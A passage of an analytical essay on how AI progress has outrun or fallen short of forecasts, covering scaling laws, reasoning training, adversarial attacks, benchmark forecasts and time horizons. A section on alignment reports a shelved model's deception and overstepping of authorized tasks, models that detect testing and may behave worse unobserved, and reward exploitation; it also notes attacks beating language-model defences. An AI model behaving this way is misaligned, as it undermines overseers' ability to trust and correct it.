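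The same paper gave developers wrong advice on how to divide computing power between model size and training text. For ten times the computing power, it recommended a model about 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computing power as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60%, and passed the score forecasters had expected for June 2023 more than a year before that date.

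Hoffmann's group fitted this formula to their results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor, and the other two measure what a model loses by being too small or by reading too little.

| Model | Floor | Too few parameters | Too little text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
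| Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.936 |

Gopher's shortage of training text added almost five times as much to its prediction error as its limited size did. The formula implies that DeepMind would have needed about eight times the computing power to match Chinchilla if it had kept enlarging Gopher by the old recipe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute-equivalent gain from the new recipe at 3.7 for a typical notable model of 2023. It also explains that the mistake persisted because the two recipes nearly agree for models as small as those Kaplan had tested and diverge as models grow.

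Chinchilla made progress faster than forecasts based on the old training recipe had predicted. Its new recipe also required much more text, which brought the shortage of good text closer.

### Examples and worked steps in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model for each new task. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3's predecessor correctly answered only 4% of Natural Questions, a benchmark made from real Google searches. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) thought it plausible that scale would make models much better at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 answered about 15% of the questions with no examples and 30% with examples, without any change to its parameters. The researchers had guessed that scale would help, so the result surprised outsiders more than it surprised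 them. It changed practice because one model could now serve many purposes without retraining.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on it. By naively extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, almost 20,000 times as many as PaLM, to solve 80% of the problems.

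Within months, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found a way around this. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they gave the model a prompt containing eight problems with worked solutions instead of just answers, and the model then wrote out its own steps. PaLM's score rose from 18% to 57%. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023, 17 months after the extrapolation.

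Writing out steps helps because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that must answer immediately makes one pass through its layers before producing the first digit, while one that first writes 100 tokens of working makes 100 more passes and can read its own intermediate results. Cobbe's extrapolation assumed that developers would keep using the same method. It may have been accurate for that method, but nobody had a reason to test it.

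In Wei's experiments, the technique did little for small models and often made them perform worse. Researchers who had tried it only on small models would have concluded that it didn't work.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the compute-equivalent gain from prompting techniques as a group in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a survey of methods that developers apply after the main training run, which also include tools and fine-tuning. Most of the methods raised scores on the benchmark in question more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would. These estimates probably overstate the gain across all tasks, because they come from benchmarks that suited each method.

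### Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

A prompt can only draw out reasoning that a model can already produce, but reinforcement learning can improve the reasoning itself if a program can check the final answer. The model attempts the same problem many times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25. Training reinforces the right attempts, which are 0.75 above the average, and discourages the wrong ones, which are 0.25 below it. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts is only 1.6% for a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries, compared with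 93% for one that succeeds 15% of the time.

The method could therefore fail for years and then start to work without being changed. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this happened in large part because base models had become good enough to earn some reward by themselves. The method then produced large gains. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written solutions to copy, had raised a model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71%.

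A forecaster who watched only the loss from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would have seen no sign of this. Anthropic has compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures:

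| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining computation, though the models also cost much more to run. The move may also have increased the rate of progress, rather than only raising capability once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. That break comes five months before o1, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed. The time horizon tracked by the evaluation group METR began growing 40% faster in October 2024, which fits o1 better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence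 of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

### How much progress comes from methods

Researchers can also estimate the combined effect of all improvements in methods from how much less computing power a given level of capability requires each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

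Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates, with error bars running from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The estimates are uncertain because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, and benchmarks saturate before anyone can follow a trend for long. The article's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, which is symmetric in logarithms (a factor of five each way).

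In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, so these models used at most five times as much computation as GPT-4 did three and a half years earlier. Sixfold annual gains over the same period would compound to a factor of about 500.

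Kaplan argues that the computing power behind a training run is a poor guide to what a model can do. He also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's spending supports this. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports a rise from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a company needs ever more computing power to find better methods, a chip shortage would slow both the growth in computing power and the discovery of methods. An estimate that credits methods with most of the progress could then mislead a forecaster about the effect of the shortage.

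### A few large finds or many small ones

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017 and replaced an older design called the LSTM. Researchers disagree about how much progress it explains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credits it with about 20% of the gains over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to it.

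Much of the disagreement is about whether a better method gives the same advantage at every scale. If the loss above the floor falls as *C*^(−0.06) with the old design and *C*^(−0.08) with the new one, the compute-equivalent gain grows as *C*^(1 − 0.06/0.08), or *C*^0.25. A training run 10,000 times larger then makes the new design's advantage ten times larger. Gundlach's group found a pattern like this when they trained small LSTMs and transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

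They extended the curves to 2023 budgets and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain, nearly all of it from a few large discoveries. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7. Everything else they included, such as better activation functions and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, accounts for a combined factor of about 2.6. Most individual changes contributed a factor of less than 1.5.

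However, their largest LSTM had only 20.5 million parameters, and the article from Epoch AI objects that they infer gains at budgets several orders of magnitude beyond any they tested. They also ran no experiments on training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Patel and Han paired each year's public training recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data was worth a factor of 12 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. The data improved through successively wider collections and better filters, which looks more like many small steps than one discovery. Patel and Han warn that small models may benefit unusually strongly from clean text, and that new recipes may have helped mainly by stopping very large training runs from breaking down.

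In both experiments, the improvements overlapped. The factors 12 and 3.7 multiply to 44, but the 2025 recipe and the 2025 data together gave a gain of only about 15. In Gundlach's experiments, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9. A forecaster who combines the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore overestimate the total.

If most progress comes from large discoveries, it will fall slightly short of its long-run trend in most years and far exceed it in a few. Progress could therefore be slower than forecast more often than it is faster, even if the forecast has the trend right.

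### Attacks that still work

Adversarial examples have lasted the longest of these obstacles. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice.

Later work traced much of the effect to the way small changes add up across many pixel values. Near any given picture, a classifier behaves roughly like a weighted sum of those values. Random changes mostly cancel, so their total effect grows with the square root of the number of values. An attacker who knows the weights can push every value in the harmful direction, which makes the effect grow in proportion to the number of values. A small color photograph has about 150,000 values, so a deliberate change moves the result roughly 390 times as far as a random change of the same size.

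Researchers have proposed many defences and broken most of them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and one partly. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had got past 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had originally reported almost no successful attacks.

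Greater ability has not solved the problem. KataGo plays Go far better than any person, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Human amateurs could easily beat that opponent. In 2021, forecasters overestimated the next year's progress on a robustness benchmark.

Still, average benchmark scores rose throughout these years, so a forecast of test scores could ignore adversarial examples. They mainly restrict where people can use a model, because an assistant that reads web pages will eventually read one that somebody wrote to mislead it. A forecast of when companies will let AI handle payments unsupervised would have to account for that risk.

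### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow, a pattern they called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners out of 99 submissions. In one task, someone pays €10 for a 90% chance of winning €100 and loses, and the model has to say whether the bet was worth taking. It was, but larger models were more likely to answer based on the result.

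Most of these failures did not last. Later that year, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, tested the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. Performance still fell steadily with model size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered in the largest model. A few months later, GPT-4 answered all the betting questions correctly.

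Entrants chose tasks for the prize because the larger models of the time did worse on them, so some recovery was likely. Still, a forecaster who extended the downward trend would have been wrong about its direction. Similar failures keep appearing in new settings. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues constructed tasks on which reasoning models become less accurate the longer they reason.

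### Improvements that did not carry over

Researchers have proposed hundreds of changes to the transformer, usually with experiments that show a gain. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase and compared them on equal terms. Most made no meaningful difference, and those that helped were mostly minor changes or had been developed in the same codebase. Each original paper was in effect a prediction that other developers would see the same gain, and by that standard the study found many slow surprises.

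A few of the surviving changes, including a simpler way of normalizing the signals inside a network, became standard in later models. Gundlach's group found these to be among the changes worth less than a factor of two.

Gains can also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested several replacements for the usual rule for updating parameters. The best were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned version of the usual rule at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. Experiments on small models can therefore mislead in either direction, but it is easier to discover that a promising method fades than that an unpromising one would have improved.

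These failures took up research time, but none of them slowed frontier progress relative to its trend, because developers kept using what already worked.

### The pretraining disappointments of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. This was the kind of slow surprise that Shah had imagined in 2022. Six months later, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) listed as an open question whether the returns from pretraining were "really mostly dead".

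OpenAI's records, published two years after those reports, give a partial answer. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private collection of code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to those losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

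GPT-4.5, the large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, did better on these measures than its reputation suggests. Its loss was 0.028 below that of GPT-4o, released nine months earlier, and at the old rate that improvement would have taken more than a year. It also beat GPT-4o by ten points on Anthropic's index. But o1 was already ahead of both. It was made by applying reinforcement learning to a base model no better than GPT-4o, and this raised capability more than GPT-4.5's additional pretraining did.

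Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives a similar account, in which pretraining had become boring while attention moved to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, puts more emphasis on how little the loss changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the bend in the curve could be an artifact of the measurement, and notes that the test collection was small.

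Anthropic's figures make it less likely that the turn is purely an artifact, but they also make it look smaller. According to figures in 机器之心, three successive Claude models from June 2024 to February 2025 had the same loss, 0.279. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, and by about 0.04 a year from then to November 2026, counting an unreleased model. The rate doubled, a much smaller change than OpenAI's sevenfold one, although the two companies measure loss on different text.

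The disappointment with pretraining lasted about 15 months at OpenAI, from the first reports until the loss began to fall faster. Capability did not slow down in the meantime. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend in the Epoch index began around when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. The faster fall in loss has not yet been followed by a comparable acceleration in the index, according to METR. The reports were accurate about one method, but anyone who used them to forecast slower progress overall would have underestimated how fast capability improved.

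### Alignment as a brake

Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, has recently begun to affect release dates. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that such training "often generalizes poorly", meaning a model may behave well only in situations like those it was trained on. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests. Its faults reportedly included deception and going beyond authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

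Amodei announced at the end of November that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Anthropic chose the delay more out of general caution than because of any one failed test.

It is unclear whether the problem will grow. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time and found that the larger ones misbehaved less in automated tests, with the average misbehavior score falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest model was also the best at detecting that it was being tested, so it may behave worse outside tests. Intensive reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because a mistake in the scoring rewards the model for exploiting it.

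These delays count as slow surprises only if the forecast was about released models. In November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its index, almost seven points above the best released Claude model. A late release would not have affected a forecast about the most capable model in existence.

### The two groups compared

| Case | What somebody expected | Change in frontier practice | Direction and size | Did it last? |
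|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Similar laws known since 2017 | Developers committed to much larger runs | Fast, but no separate estimate | Yes, with corrections |
| Chinchilla | The 2020 recipe, in print | More text for each parameter | Fast, 3.7 times or more | Yes, and the gain grows with scale |
| In-context learning | Its developers thought gains with scale plausible | One model for many tasks | Fast, but no separate estimate | Yes |
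| Chain of thought | 10¹⁶ parameters for 80% on GSM8K | Models write out their steps | Fast, often above 5 times for methods of this kind | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | No clear dated forecast | A second large stage of training | Fast, about 10 times | Yes, probably with a faster trend |
| Adversarial examples | Published defences claimed success | Restrictions on use, more than changes in training | Slow for reliability, no estimate in years | Yes, since 2013 |
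| Inverse scaling | Larger models would do better | Little | Slow on 11 chosen tasks | Seven of the 11 no longer got steadily worse within months |
| Transformer changes | Each paper reported a gain | None for most | Slow relative to those claims | Yes |
| Pretraining disappointments | Gains like those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | A shift toward reinforcement learning | Slow for one method, not for the index | About 15 months at OpenAI |
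| Alignment failures | A planned release date | Stricter tests before release | Slow, by weeks | Unresolved |

The sizes in the two halves of the table are hard to compare. Researchers measure a successful method by the computing power it saves, but they have no similar unit for a method that failed or a defence that broke. At a rough rate of sixfold progress a year, a tenfold gain equals about 15 months of progress and a 3.7-fold gain about nine months, while the alignment delays so far come to a month or two. Nobody has converted the effect of adversarial examples into months, and for some uses of AI they could outweigh everything else in the table.

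Some entries are also not independent. Developers turned to reinforcement learning partly because pretraining had become a worse investment, so a surprise that slowed progress helped cause one that sped it up. A tally would count one surprise on each side, but for someone forecasting the capability index they were a single event, and the index rose faster.

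## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Almost nobody recorded a probability in advance for the discoveries behind today's models. But people have made many forecasts of AI progress with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check whether surprises tend to be in one direction. The oldest forecasts were mostly too optimistic.

### Chess, human-level AI and driverless cars

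In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The reigning champion first lost a match to a computer in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can, but they still can't.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts did this about as often as amateurs, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. If forecasters always place human-level AI about twenty years away, they aren't responding to evidence.

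Muehlhauser (2016, *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*) agreed that optimism ran high from 1956 to about 1973, but thought that later writers had exaggerated how many researchers shared it. People still quote Simon's prediction because it was bold and wrong. Lists of famous failed predictions overstate how often progress is slower than expected, just as lists of famous breakthroughs overstate how often it is faster.

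Driverless cars are a more recent disappointment. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company building the technology. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both companies were promoting their own products, so these statements are poor evidence of what a neutral forecaster expected. But they show how long it can take to turn an impressive demonstration into a product. American drivers have about one death for every 80 million miles, so a driverless car can handle nearly every mile well and still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

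None of these predictions came with a probability. Forecasting contests since 2019 have asked for probabilities, and their results look very different.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The first results came in June 2022.

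| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (recognising pictures that someone has altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The robustness result was the only one below its forecast, and it stayed within its interval.

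The MATH forecast proved too low only because Google happened to publish the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The best earlier score was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as too optimistic. The delay would hardly have changed how much the forecasters underestimated progress, since they did not expect a score above 50% until 2025.

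The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. The platform also limited how wide some of the forecasts could be. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best score that year would exceed Minerva's 2022 score.

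In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people similar questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups on the AI questions that have resolved.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
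|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If a surprise is an outcome that forecasters gave less than a 10% chance, these outcomes were, on average, surprises to the superforecasters, but only the Olympiad result was a surprise to the experts.

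The forecasters expected too much of green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, the typical forecaster did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

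Forecasts improved after people had seen progress come faster than expected. In July 2022, just after Minerva was announced, Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result was at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, even though they made their forecasts a month after Steinhardt.

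The AI Digest survey asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast that year's AI progress, and their forecasts were closer still to what happened. Epoch AI published the results.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
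| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts are therefore an unusually optimistic baseline, and a result that matched them would probably have surprised most other people. Respondents who expected such machines later made slightly more accurate forecasts in this survey, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

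### Progress that benchmarks don't measure

Forecasters have more often been too optimistic about AI when the question was not about a benchmark. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus, of which 69 could be clearly checked by June 2023. These showed no overall bias, because forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have been slightly too optimistic on economic questions. An earlier analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the site found weak signs that forecasters expected too much progress.

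Some of those overestimates are weak evidence about AI. The computing questions, for instance, covered a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Several of the leading machines had no graphics processors, the chips that usually train AI models. Counts of new papers over six months depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

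The revenue question in the AI Digest survey is the main exception. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the miss. The same respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" that year, which it did. But they expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

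### Time horizons

The best-known forecasts in 2026 concern the time horizons that METR measures. METR gives models a set of software tasks, records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the models' successes and failures:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The value *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The 80% time horizon is often about a fifth as long.

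In METR's original data, from 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. Ryan Greenblatt had thought that 2025 might go much faster, but by August, Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been only somewhat above the historical rate. He had considered an eight-hour horizon plausible by then, but the newly released GPT-5 had one of a little over two hours. He moved his timelines later as a result. This was a mild surprise in the slow direction, because he had called the faster outcome only plausible.

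The next year's errors were underestimates instead. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Five weeks later, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had already reached 14.5 hours, a figure it later corrected to about 12. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

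Her mistake was mainly in the choice of trend. Starting from five hours in January, she could have extended any of three.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and added a little, and she was surprised because that trend was out of date. Greenblatt had been disappointed because he expected a break with the trend.

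A panel of experts seems to have made the same mistake a few months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It asked for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by year-end, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The expert forecast implies one doubling about every seven months, the rate of the 2019–2025 trend. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth both groups expected by year-end came in under three weeks.

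The following month, Epoch AI reviewed the same model's hacking skills and estimated that its ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, close to the fastest trend in Cotra's table. They also concluded that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took more than eight hours, and had estimated the times for the rest. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes almost any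 reasonable forecast.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. METR may also have used more skilled people for harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

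The time-horizon scale might also overstate progress in some ranges and understate it in others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficulty for an AI rises with human working time, using results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who extrapolated from growth in the easy range would therefore have overestimated later progress. But the leading models passed 30 minutes around the start of 2025 and their horizons have grown faster since then, so the uneven scale can't explain the recent acceleration.

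### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest fast surprise of 2026 was in mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

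Days earlier, the median forecast on Metaculus had been 2035, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. A month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus date was still in the 2040s in July, and that many forecasters on the site do not keep their numbers up to date. By November, attentive forecasters therefore probably expected a date earlier than 2035, though Mowshowitz doubts that they expected one close to 2026.

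A median alone doesn't show how surprising the proof was. An earlier version of the Riemann forecast, from July 2025, appeared alongside the Metaculus question *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). The forecast's median was April 2044, with a 25% chance of a proof before June 2030 and a 25% chance of one after February 2075. Assuming a constant yearly rate up to June 2030, it gave about an 8% chance of a proof by November 2026. The proof therefore came surprisingly early, but it was less surprising than the 17-year gap to the median suggests.

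LEAP's experts had given a 20% chance that, by 2030, AI would solve or contribute substantially to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize and include the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI released a solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, so AI had done this twice with more than three years left. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance before 2030, from only 17 forecasters. It requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the way, so his proof is unlikely to count.

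One explanation for the surprise is that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than mathematicians had thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who accepted this but saw little comfort in it, since better methods for building AI might also be easier to find than people think. The explanation is weaker because the hypothesis was not an isolated case. On October 6 OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. People had also named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of very advanced AI, so it can't have been picked afterwards because it turned out to be easy.

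### Work that is harder to check

Optimistic forecasts of AI's usefulness have fared less well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers allowed AI tools on about half of the tasks, chosen at random. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers still believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

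METR's first trial is one of the clearest recorded cases of AI falling short of forecasts, because the forecasts came before the experiment and the experiment had a control group. The shortfall may have been short-lived. In February 2026, METR reported from a follow-up with newer tools that programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect, but both estimates probably understate the benefit, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

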